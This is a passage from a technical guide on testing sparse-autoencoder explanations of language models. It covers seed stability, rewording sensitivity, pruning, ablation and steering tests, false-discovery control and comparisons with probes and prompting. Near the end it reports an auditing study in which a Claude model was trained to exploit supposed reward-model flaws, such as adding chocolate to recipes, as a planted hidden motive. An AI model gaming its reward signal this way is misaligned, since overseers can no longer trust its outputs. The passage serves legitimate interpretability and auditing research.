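
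A latent that doesn't match its description may only need a narrower description. But the auditor can then no longer use the latent as evidence that the model recognised an obligation regardless of how the obligation was worded.

### Reusing an SAE on a modified model

Deliberately perturbed inputs can also change which latents fire, so good results on ordinary paraphrases don't cover text written to mislead the audit.

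The model itself can change too. Developers often prune a model, which means setting many of its weights to zero to make it cheaper to run. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, removed half the weights of four models and kept using the SAEs from the originals. They compared three ways to choose the weights. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest ones. Wanda also considers how large each weight's inputs usually are, and SparseGPT tries to keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original. The damage was worst in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B:

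| Pruning method | Explained variance | SCR top-10 | TPP top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.876 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 0.778 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 0.851 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.828 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning made reconstruction moderately worse, but SCR and TPP, the two scores based on removing latents, fell by more than half. Reconstruction alone would have made the old SAE look safer to reuse than it was. The fall in SCR is more informative than the fall in TPP, although Chanin's audit found faults in both scores.

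Gupte and colleagues attribute the ranking of the methods to how far pruning moves the activations. If the activation moves by $\delta$, and the SAE's output changes by at most $L$ times as much as its input, the length of the reconstruction error grows by at most $(1 + L)\lVert\delta\rVert$. This is a helpful guide, but the assumed limit on output changes fails for JumpReLU SAEs such as Gemma Scope's, where a tiny change in the input can switch a latent on or off.

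The pruned models also predicted text poorly. Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity (the exponential of its loss in nats) of 212 after Wanda and 141 after SparseGPT. For comparison, Neuronpedia lists a loss of 2.94 nats for the unpruned model on different text, which is a perplexity of about 19. Even if an SAE still reconstructs the pruned models' activations, it isn't necessarily explaining a model anyone would use.

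*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) gives a similar ranking for the official SAEs of two Gemma models. In Gemma 3 1B, the share of variance the SAE left unexplained rose from 1.1% to 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights, and to 7.7% after magnitude pruning. Magnitude pruning also cut the average number of active latents from 11.4 to 4.5. In that case, treating a missing latent as evidence about the model's reasoning would badly mislead an auditor.

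There is less evidence on fine-tuning, which continues a model's training, for example to turn it into a chat assistant. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) describes using Gemma Scope SAEs, trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, on the chat version. On web text, replacing activations with reconstructions raised the loss by similar amounts, 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. But fine-tuning probably changes a model more in conversations than on web text, and an average loss doesn't show whether individual latents kept their meaning.

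### Running the tests

An auditor can combine the tests as follows:

1. Write down the latent's description, which changes to a text should leave it active, and which should switch it off.
2. Train more SAEs with the same data and settings but different seeds, and look for a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. Check that the match also fires on the same texts. If it reappears in all of $n$ extra runs, the 95% lower bound on its reappearance probability is $0.05^{1/n}$, which is only 37% for three runs and 74% for ten.
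3. Collect at least 100 independent texts that activate the latent, at all strengths. Write about three rewordings of each, and have someone who can't see the activations check the meaning.
4. For each text, calculate the share of rewordings that activate the latent. The sensitivity is the average of these shares, and with $n$ texts its 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar{s} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

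where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the shares between texts. For 100 texts with an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the interval is 0.74–0.86. Treating the 300 rewordings as independent would make it too narrow, at about 0.75–0.85. If the latent never drops out, the formula gives an interval of zero width. In that case, use one rewording per text and the $3/n$ rule, which puts the sensitivity above about 97% for 100 texts.

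5. Measure how often the latent fires on rewordings of unrelated texts. A sensitivity of 0.80 means little if this rate is 0.70.
6. Record the margin on the text that the explanation is about. In a JumpReLU SAE, this is the latent's score minus its threshold. If similar margins often led to dropout in step 4, treat the latent's presence or absence on that text as uncertain.
7. If the model has changed since the SAE was trained, run the old and new versions on the same texts. Compare the reconstruction error, the number of active latents and which latents are active, then repeat steps 3 to 6 on the new version. If the results are clearly worse, train a new SAE on the modified model.

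## Testing a feature by intervention

A latent can reappear in every training run and stay active when someone rewords the lease, yet have no effect on the model's advice. To find out whether it has an effect, researchers have to change the latent inside the model and measure how the output changes.

### Ablation, steering and gradients

Zero-ablation subtracts a latent's contribution, $z_j d_j$, from the activation. Mean-ablation sets the latent to its average strength instead of zero. Steering adds a chosen amount of the latent's direction, $s\,d_j$, whether or not it was active.

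All three edits start from the original activation and leave the reconstruction error in place. Suppose the model scores "don't sign" 2.0 higher than "sign". Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction reduces the gap to 1.2, and also removing the latent reduces it to 0.9. Comparing 0.9 with 2.0 would attribute an effect of 1.1 to the latent, but 0.8 of that comes from discarding the reconstruction error. Comparing 0.9 with 1.2 avoids this mistake but measures the latent's effect in the patched model, which may respond differently from the original.

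The result of an intervention also depends on how much it removes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a switch from erasing the activation's entire component along $d_j$ to subtracting only $z_j d_j$. Erasing the entire component also removes what overlapping latents contributed to it.

Ablating thousands of latents one by one is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from the output's gradient, $g$, as they do for error nodes. For small edits,

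$$\text{effect of ablation} \approx -z_j\,(g \cdot d_j), \qquad \text{effect of steering} \approx s\,(g \cdot d_j)$$

If the latent's strength is 3 and $g \cdot d_j$ is 0.2, ablating it should lower the preference by about 0.6. One backward pass gives this estimate for every latent. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used such estimates to find networks of latents that cause a behaviour.

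### Why activation data cannot fix the effect

Many researchers choose latents by correlation, for example by picking those that are more active when the model gives a certain answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that correlational data generally can't determine what an intervention will do.

If a model's activations on many leases never vary along some unit vector $v$, a record of those activations and the model's outputs contains no information about how the model would respond to a change along $v$. Adding $c\,v \cdot (x - x_1)$ to the output, where $x$ is the current activation and $x_1$ is any recorded one, would leave every recorded output the same. But steering by $s$ along $v$ would then change the output by an extra $cs$. Since $c$ can be any number, the record is compatible with any effect of steering along $v$.

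Guo and colleagues compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, so each group had at most eleven prompts. The differences between eleven activations span at most ten directions out of thousands, so nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more directions, but a correlation can still differ from the effect of an edit.

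To measure this difference, they fitted a linear probe, here a straight line that predicts the output from the activation's component along $d_j$. The line's slope times the average edit gives a predicted change, $\rho$. The intervention attribution, $\alpha$, is the average change that the gradients predict for the same edit. Guo and colleagues prove that

$$\rho - \alpha = \text{curvature} + \text{omitted variables} - \text{covariance}$$

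**Curvature** (the paper's "Stein residual") arises when the slope fitted across prompts differs from the model's sensitivity on each prompt. Suppose a latent has strength 0 on half the prompts and 4 on the others, and the output jumps by 2 at some strength between them but is flat near 0 and near 4. The fitted slope is 0.5, but slightly changing the latent's strength on any of these prompts doesn't change the output.

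**Omitted variables** are other parts of the activation that change along with the latent. If legal language and a formal tone always occur together, and only the tone affects the model's advice, a probe on legal language will still predict the advice, but steering legal language alone will have no effect. The term also covers edits to tokens that the probe doesn't read.

The covariance between a latent's strength and the output's sensitivity to it matters for ablation, because ablation removes more on some prompts than on others. Suppose a latent has strength 4 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, and the output's sensitivity to it is 0.5 where it is active and 0 elsewhere. Ablation lowers the output by 2 on half the prompts, or by 1.0 on average. Multiplying the average strength (2) by the average sensitivity (0.25) gives only 0.5, and the covariance accounts for the other 0.5. Steering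 makes the same edit on every prompt, so its covariance term is zero.

### How well gradients predict ablation

Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A method based on association had selected 39 latents for this kind of question, and the researchers ablated the ones it ranked first and 23rd:

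| | Latent ranked 1st | Latent ranked 23rd |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the edit | 97.0 | 24.2 |
| Probability of "Turkish" afterwards | 0.353 | 0.403 |
| Change the gradient predicted | 0.012 | 0.224 |
| Measured change | 0.015 | 0.201 |

The last two rows show changes in log probability, measured in standard deviations for this task. The edit to the top-ranked latent was four times as large as the edit to the other latent but had less than a tenth of the effect. Removing the other latent raised the probability of "Turkish", so that latent had been suppressing it. The researchers picked this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required the gradient method to do better, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

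The broader test covered GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for the probe.

The probe did worse than chance because predictions of no change counted as wrong. It read only the last token, so it predicted no change whenever the latent was inactive there. Probes that averaged over all tokens rarely predicted no change, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient's in 16–54% of cases. The gradient therefore does have an advantage, though the headline comparison exaggerates how often a better-designed probe would fail.

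Gradients also helped choose latents for steering. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues looked for the selected latent with the largest response per unit of steering. When edits were as large as each latent's highest natural activation, the gradient ranked the right latent first in 16 combinations. The association score did so in 3, about as many as expected by chance. When edits were five times as large, the gradient was right in only 5.

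Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, got much weaker results on sentiment in GPT-2 Small. Three attribution methods agreed fairly well with each other (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but their correlations with the measured size of steering effects were below 0.3. This is probably because the methods explained the output of a separate sentiment classifier trained on the latents, whereas the interventions changed GPT-2's own preference between "wonderful" and "awful". A gradient is useful here only if it is a gradient of the output the auditor wants to explain.

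### Latents that track wrong answers

An auditor might hope to correct a model's mistakes by finding and suppressing the latents that signal them. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for such latents in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B using about 7,000 multiple-choice questions. They compared each model's confident wrong answers with its confident right answers. They called a latent "pure incorrectness" if it was significantly more active on the wrong answers but had no similar link to uncertainty.

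Suppressing latents one at a time in Llama left accuracy almost unchanged for 68% of the 137 tested, and the average change was −0.03 percentage points. In Gemma, 42% of the 195 latents tested caused no change, and the average was −0.01 points. Suppressing one latent linked to uncertainty cut Llama's accuracy by more than 10 points, so the test could detect effects.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track their errors internally without using that information. A simpler explanation is that many of these latents don't track errors. The researchers tested thousands of latents at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. When they moved the cutoff for confidence, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness latents kept their classification, and classifiers built on these latents predicted whether an answer was right barely better than chance.

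Measuring accuracy can also miss real effects. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent in the Turkish example raised the answer's probability by 5 percentage points without changing the model's top choice, so a test based on accuracy would have missed the effect. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) instead measured the margin between the correct answer and its competitors. They first excluded latents that responded to artefacts such as the order of the options. Intervening on the remaining latents shifted the margin more, and corrected more wrong answers, than intervening on random ones. Some latents associated with errors therefore do affect answers, but the association alone doesn't show which ones.

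### Testing thousands of latents

At the 5% level, a test gives a false positive for about one in twenty latents that have no effect. If an auditor tests all 16,384 latents in a dictionary and none has a real effect, about 819 will test positive. If 100 have real effects and the test finds them all, about 814 others will also test positive, so 89% of the positives will be false.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each latent then needs a p-value below 0.000003, which may exclude most real effects. Researchers who can tolerate a few mistakes often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false hits among all the hits. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

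$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i\,q}{m}$$

where $i$ is its rank, $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept. It then accepts that latent and all those before it. With 16,384 latents and $q$ = 10%, accepting 100 latents requires the hundredth p-value to be at most 0.0006.

#### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. Each copy has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but carries no extra information about the label. A classifier then receives both the originals and the copies, and each latent gets a score $W$, the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight. If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, its copy is as likely to win as it is, so the number of large negative scores indicates how many of the large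 positive ones are flukes. The method picks the lowest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of latents with } W \le -t}{\text{number of latents with } W \ge t} \le q$$

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. At $q$ = 10%, 129 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had negative scores at least as large in magnitude as the cutoff for passing.

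The guarantee covers the average over many repetitions, so more than 13 of these 129 latents could be false discoveries, contrary to what the paper suggests. The other 75% aren't necessarily noise, since a latent can fail because the sample was too small or because another latent carries the same information. The method for generating the copies also assumes that activations follow a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for latents that are usually zero. Most importantly for an auditor, the test uses labels for whether a review is positive and never intervenes on the model, so passing is evidence only that a latent helps predict the sentiment of the text.

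#### Anytime-valid tests

Ordinary tests assume a sample size fixed in advance. A researcher who checks the result after every few prompts and stops as soon as it is significant will get far more than 5% false positives. Anytime-valid tests allow repeated checking and early stopping.

They work like a series of bets. Suppose the auditor ablates the chosen latent and a control latent on each lease, and the null hypothesis is that the chosen one has the larger effect at most half the time. The auditor starts with 1 unit and, on each lease, bets half of the current total that the chosen latent will have the larger effect. A win multiplies the total by 1.5, and a loss halves it. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the betting continues. Eight wins in a row would bring the total above 20. With a true win rate of 80%, reaching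 20 would typically take about 16 leases.

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* applied this idea to ablations of 89 candidate latents in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "John gave a drink to" with the right name. Khera controlled the false discovery rate at 5% with a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that uses winnings instead of p-values and remains valid however the latents are correlated. Six latents passed, which required the bets on each to turn 1 unit into about 300. Five of the six already had published descriptions that fitted the task. Knockoffs found none on the same data, but the two methods test different things, so this doesn't show that knockoffs work less well for their own purpose.

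| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg | A limit on the expected share of false hits, if the p-values are valid and not dependent in an unfavourable way | Anything the individual tests don't measure |
| Knockoffs | The same limit for association with a label, if the copies imitate the latents correctly | Whether the latent affects the model's output |
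| Anytime-valid ablation tests | The same limit for effects of ablation, even if the researcher stops early | Whether the description explains the effect, and whether it occurs on other kinds of text |

### Description quality and steering

A good description might still help find latents that steer well. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE types and six sparsity levels. It compared each SAE's average description score with a steering score, for which a language model judged whether the steered text contained the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

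The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between the quality of an SAE's descriptions and how well it steered was 0.30, so for two SAEs picked at random, the one with the better descriptions also steered better about 65% of the time. Sparsity may explain part of this correlation, because at a fixed L0 the average was only 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Wang and colleagues then kept only latents whose amplification strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved in all three models, but its correlation with description scores fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Description scores are therefore a poor way to choose an SAE for steering. But the study compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a well-described latent steers better than a badly described one in the same SAE.

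*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored individual latents in two ways. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a latent match the tokens its direction promotes. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent makes those promoted tokens more likely. Few latents scored highly on both, and most descriptions cover only what activates a latent, which suggests why descriptions are weakly linked to steering effects. Discarding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

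### How an intervention can mislead

**Edits can be too large.** Arad and colleagues steered Gemma with a latent whose direction promotes "hair". At a moderate strength the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at a high strength it only repeated "hair". Pushing an activation far beyond its normal range shows how the model breaks down, which may have little to do with the latent's usual role. Gradients also predict the effects of large edits poorly. When Guo and colleagues steered latents at five times their highest natural activation, the measured effects differed from the gradient-based predictions by more than half for most latents.

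Gradients can also wrongly predict the effect of ablating several latents together. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, they predicted that ablating either of two sets of ten latents would make "Italian" more likely. Both ablations made it less likely, even though the predictions for single latents were close.

**Other parts of the model can compensate.** *Causal Interventions*, a page of research notes, describes the Hydra effect, in which ablating one component makes another contribute more. If ablating a latent has little effect, the latent may be unimportant, or a backup may have compensated for it. Ablating the suspected backup at the same time can help distinguish these cases. Similar latents in the dictionary are likely backups, since a concept may have split between them.

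**A latent's effect may differ from its label.** Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, then ablated latents linked to a probe for truthfulness. Ablating sixteen latents that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's gradient changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for latents linked only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The model still gave valid answers, so the ablation hadn't just broken it. But of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy didn't improve. Removing the latents made the model less likely to answer "True" without making it more honest.

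**Controls can be too weak.** Most latents are inactive on any one token, so ablating sixteen random ones often changes almost nothing. Tiwari and colleagues matched their controls by number but not by activity. The comparison with latents linked only to the probe is more informative. In that comparison, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5% when they chose latents on one half of the data and ablated them on the other.

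**The test may use too few prompts, or the wrong ones.** If removing a latent changes 5% of answers, a test on 20 prompts has a 36% chance of showing no change. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows that the choice of intervention can matter even more. One simplified version of an image classifier matched the original 98% of the time when the test swapped a tenth of the internal values between images, but 56% of the time when it swapped half. More samples narrow the uncertainty around each figure but don't show which test is relevant to the claim.

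### A minimal protocol

An auditor who suspects that the "contractual obligation" latent made the model advise against signing could test it as follows:

1. Write down the output to measure, such as the model's preference for "don't sign" over "sign", the expected direction of the change and the smallest effect that would matter. Split the leases into a selection half and a test half.
2. On the selection half, rank the latents by the gradient of that output. Keep a few candidates, and check that each is active on enough leases. Ablating an inactive latent does nothing, however good its label. In a toy setting, Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that 9% of the latents whose directions matched a true feature in a well-trained SAE never fired when that feature was present. In a degraded SAE the share reached 77%.
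3. For each candidate, choose control latents that are active on the same leases about as often and as strongly. If the candidate's effect exceeds that of all $n$ controls, the p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a single candidate needs at least 19 controls to reach 5%. Ten candidates with a Bonferroni correction need 199 each.
4. On the test half, subtract each latent's contribution at every token and keep the reconstruction error. Record the change in preference as well as any change in the final answer.
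5. Treat each lease as one observation. If the difference between the candidate's effect and the average control's has a standard deviation of 1, detecting an average difference of 0.2 takes about 200 leases for an 80% chance of success. Use an anytime-valid test if the plan is to stop early.
6. Repeat with mean-ablation, then steer in both directions without exceeding the latent's natural range. An effect that appears under only one kind of edit supports a narrower claim.
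7. Look for side effects by measuring the KL divergence on unrelated text and asking other questions about the same leases. If the model becomes more negative about everything, the latent isn't specific to signing.
8. If nothing changes, ablate the latent together with its closest neighbours, and repeat the test on a latent with a known effect. Call the candidate inert only if the joint ablation also has no effect and the test detects the known one.

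If a latent passes the intervention test, the auditor can say, for example, that removing it lowers the model's preference for not signing by 0.4 on leases like these. To say that the model advised against signing because it recognised an obligation, the auditor also needs evidence that the latent tracks obligations and that the effect disappears when the lease contains no obligation.

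## Deciding whether to rely on an explanation

It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least compute and stop once one of them refutes the claim. A bad description or a large reconstruction error can rule out an explanation before an intervention on 200 leases, which takes thousands of runs of the model.

### The checks in order of cost

| Check | Main cost | Section with the details |
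|---|---|---|
| Change the text and ask the model again | A few runs of the model | None, since this needs no SAE |
| Reconstruction error on the relevant texts, and active latents outside the pool | A few runs per text | *Measuring what the reconstruction loses*; *Bounding the model's loss through its reconstruction* |
| Detection score, with near misses among the texts | Under a cent for the scorer, plus the time to find near misses | *Scoring the written description* |
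| Ablation with matched control latents | Thousands of runs | *Testing a feature by intervention* |
| Precision and recall for a concept | Several hundred texts that people have labelled | *Checking whether the dictionary contains the concept* |
| Rewordings | Several hundred rewordings that people have read | *Testing whether a feature stays the same* |
| Random controls and new seeds | Training more SAEs | *Comparing scores with random controls*; *Testing whether a feature stays the same* |

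The order of the checks can change. For example, if a public collection already includes several seeds, comparing them takes little work and can come earlier. The auditor has to choose a layer before running any checks (*Choosing the layer*), and should run every check on the model that gave the advice, because results from a smaller model may not carry over (*Allowing for the size of the model*).

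### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. A model advises a user not to sign a lease. A latent labelled "legal language" is strongly active on a clause that makes the tenant pay for repairs, and someone suggests that the model advised against signing because it recognised this obligation. The model's preference for "don't sign" over "sign" is 2.0 on this lease. The auditor decides in advance that an effect below 0.2 is too small to matter, and sets limits of 0.3 nats for the rise in loss, 0.75 for the detection score and 0.7 for sensitivity.

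The auditor first rewrites the clause so that the landlord pays for repairs. The model's preference for not signing falls to 1.5, so the clause matters, but the model still advises against signing. This refutes the strongest version of the explanation, that the model would have recommended the lease without the obligation. Recognising the obligation may still have added to the model's preference for not signing, which is a weaker claim.

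On 200 leases, the patched model's loss is 0.12 nats higher than the original's, which is within the limit. Every latent that is active on the user's lease was also active on the calibration text. But gradient attribution assigns about a quarter of the preference to the reconstruction error, so the latents can't fully explain it.

The label "legal language" gets a detection score of only 0.58, because the scorer also applies it to statutes and wills. The auditor changes the description to "wording that creates an obligation in a contract" and tests it on 200 new texts. The scorer recognises 84 of the 100 activating texts and wrongly accepts 12 of the 100 others, for a score of 0.86.

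Ablating the latent lowers the preference by 0.40 on average over 200 test leases, and by the same amount on the user's lease. None of 19 matched controls has as large an effect, which gives a p-value of 0.05. When people reword 100 activating texts three times each, the latent's sensitivity is 0.82, with a confidence interval of 0.76–0.88. The latent also fires on 15% of rewordings of unrelated contract clauses.

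For the last check, the auditor trains three ordinary SAEs from new seeds and a control SAE with a frozen encoder. Of 1,000 control latents, 12 have a detection score of 0.86 or more. The auditor had considered three candidate latents, and the best of three random control latents would score that high about 3.6% of the time. Two of the three new ordinary SAEs contain a matching latent.

The auditor can rely on a limited version of the explanation, which is that recognising an obligation adds to the model's preference for not signing leases like these, and accounts for about a fifth of that preference on this lease. Relying on the original explanation without a limit would have required the advice to change when the obligation was removed. If the matched controls had had just as much effect, or if the latent had responded to the word "shall" instead of obligations, the auditor should have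 rejected even the weaker claim.

### Which checks each use needs

| Check | Generating hypotheses | Monitoring for a known concept | Explaining an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Optional | Optional | Needed, on the prompt itself |
| Description score | A rough check is enough | Precision and recall replace it | Needed |
| Precision and recall | Optional | Needed, at a realistic frequency | Needed if the absence of a latent is part of the argument |
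| Intervention | Needed only for hypotheses about the model's behaviour | Not needed | Needed |
| Rewordings | Optional | Needed, including attempts to evade the monitor | Needed, with the latent's margin on the prompt |
| Random controls and new seeds | Optional | Optional | Needed to claim that the latent matches a feature |

A researcher who uses latents to generate hypotheses can tolerate mistakes because the hypotheses are tested later. Suppose a latent leads the researcher to hypothesize that headlines about protests get more clicks. The researcher can label the headlines for that concept directly and test the correlation without the SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that this test catches an unreliable latent, whereas in monitoring or steering an unreliable latent does direct harm.

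A monitor has to work on texts that nobody has seen yet. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of those sentences, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Testing the latent on the languages that users write in would have exposed this failure, but an ablation test wouldn't have.

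### What combining checks costs

Every extra check also rejects some sound explanations. If five independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of them, together they reject

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

If the errors overlap, the share of sound explanations rejected is smaller, and it can't exceed 25%. To keep the total at 5%, each check could reject only about 1% of sound explanations. That requires more data or looser limits, and looser limits let more wrong explanations through.

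Combining checks often catches fewer wrong explanations than an auditor might expect. Suppose each check detects half of all wrong explanations. If the checks were independent, only 1 in 32 wrong explanations would pass all five. But an explanation is often wrong in just one way. If its only fault is that the latent has no effect on the answer, only the intervention can detect it, so half of such explanations would pass. Checks that the claim doesn't depend on therefore add little, and they can still reject correct explanations.

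The studies behind these checks test one or a few at a time, and none runs the full set on explanations known to be wrong, so the error rates of the combined procedure are unknown. Researchers could estimate them by training a model to give advice for a known reason, writing true and false explanations of that advice, and counting how many of each pass.

### Comparing SAEs with probes and prompts

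A latent may still be useful when its explanation fails. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian concepts with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor should rewrite such a description and test the new version. If the latent itself fails, a simpler tool may work.

For monitoring, the obvious alternative to an SAE is a linear probe on the model's original activations. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 classification tasks, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. When they kept whichever method did best on validation data, adding SAE classifiers to the five standard methods slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them didn't help when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced either. Compared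 directly with logistic regression, SAE classifiers did worse when some labels were wrong and often generalised worse to altered texts.

They also show how a weak baseline can make SAEs look good. SAE classifiers that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE classifier used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, its win rate rose to 19.6%, but the baseline still read only the last token. Once the baseline could also combine information from all tokens, the SAE's win rate fell to 8.7%.

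In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, so these experiments don't test whether an SAE breaks activations down correctly. Marks considers it a fairer test to have a person read the latents' descriptions and remove the latents that a classifier shouldn't use. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision also reflected failures on other tasks, known faults such as absorption and low sensitivity, and a lack of convincing successes.

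Marks's objection is a reasonable defence of SAEs as explanations, but someone who needs a monitor should use whatever detects the concept best. Probes also need testing on new kinds of text. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in 11 models and got AUCs of 0.80–0.97 on one set of questions. Probes trained on a single dataset were close to guessing on others, with AUCs of 0.39–0.66. Training on several datasets raised this to 0.73–0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

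Steering has an even simpler alternative, which is to ask the model for the behaviour in the prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the methods on 500 concepts from published latent descriptions. The steering score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings for concept, instruction-following and fluency. The detection column gives AUCs:

| Method | Steering | Detection |
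|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means finds a direction for a concept by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. In detection, most of the SAE's deficit disappeared when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent, so the published descriptions were responsible for much of the deficit. Choosing latents this way didn't improve steering.

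Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels can also help with steering. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. With tags from several forums, the SAE steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but usually less well than prompting.

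The comparison with LoRA isn't direct, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts rather than the new labels. Prompting also did better on the new labels, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels alone wouldn't explain why the gap between SAEs and prompting nearly closed on the score for including the concept. Their result shows that some well-matched latents steer well, but an auditor who needs to explain a particular answer can't restrict the search to the 50 best matches.

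### Using SAEs to discover unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that these comparisons all give the method a concept to detect or promote, whereas SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. A researcher has to think of deposits before building a probe for them, but an SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts, and the researcher can pick out those that predict the outcome of interest.

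Peng and colleagues' best evidence comes from data analysis. In a 2025 study they cite, researchers trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the latents that predicted an outcome such as clicks on a headline, and turned the descriptions of those latents into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. Peng and colleagues also cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyme. After a first line ending in "grab it", a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and interventions supported the idea that it plans its rhymes.

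The evidence from audits is less favourable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find a hidden motive planted in a model. Anthropic researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed supposed flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, and the model had learned to exploit them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes.

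This was a discovery task, yet access to an SAE didn't reliably help the agents. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but apparently none for flaws in reward models. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the fictional study, but this SAE's training data didn't include it. The argument for using SAEs for discovery therefore depends on the dictionary containing the unknown concept, which is hard to check in advance. Baselines can also be strong, and the agents did well when they could only search the pretraining data.

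### Natural language autoencoders

The agents did better with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in ordinary text instead of a list of latents. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser reads an activation and writes a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises

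$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \text{AR}(t) \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the activation, scaled to length one, $t$ is the verbaliser's text and $\text{AR}$ is the reconstructor. Before this, both parts learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and this largely keeps the text readable. The NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the scaled activations.

In the most useful example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's text mentioned Russian well before the answer began, suggesting that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found translated prompts paired with answers still in the original language. In the planted-motive test, agents with an NLA sometimes identified the cause without access to the training data.

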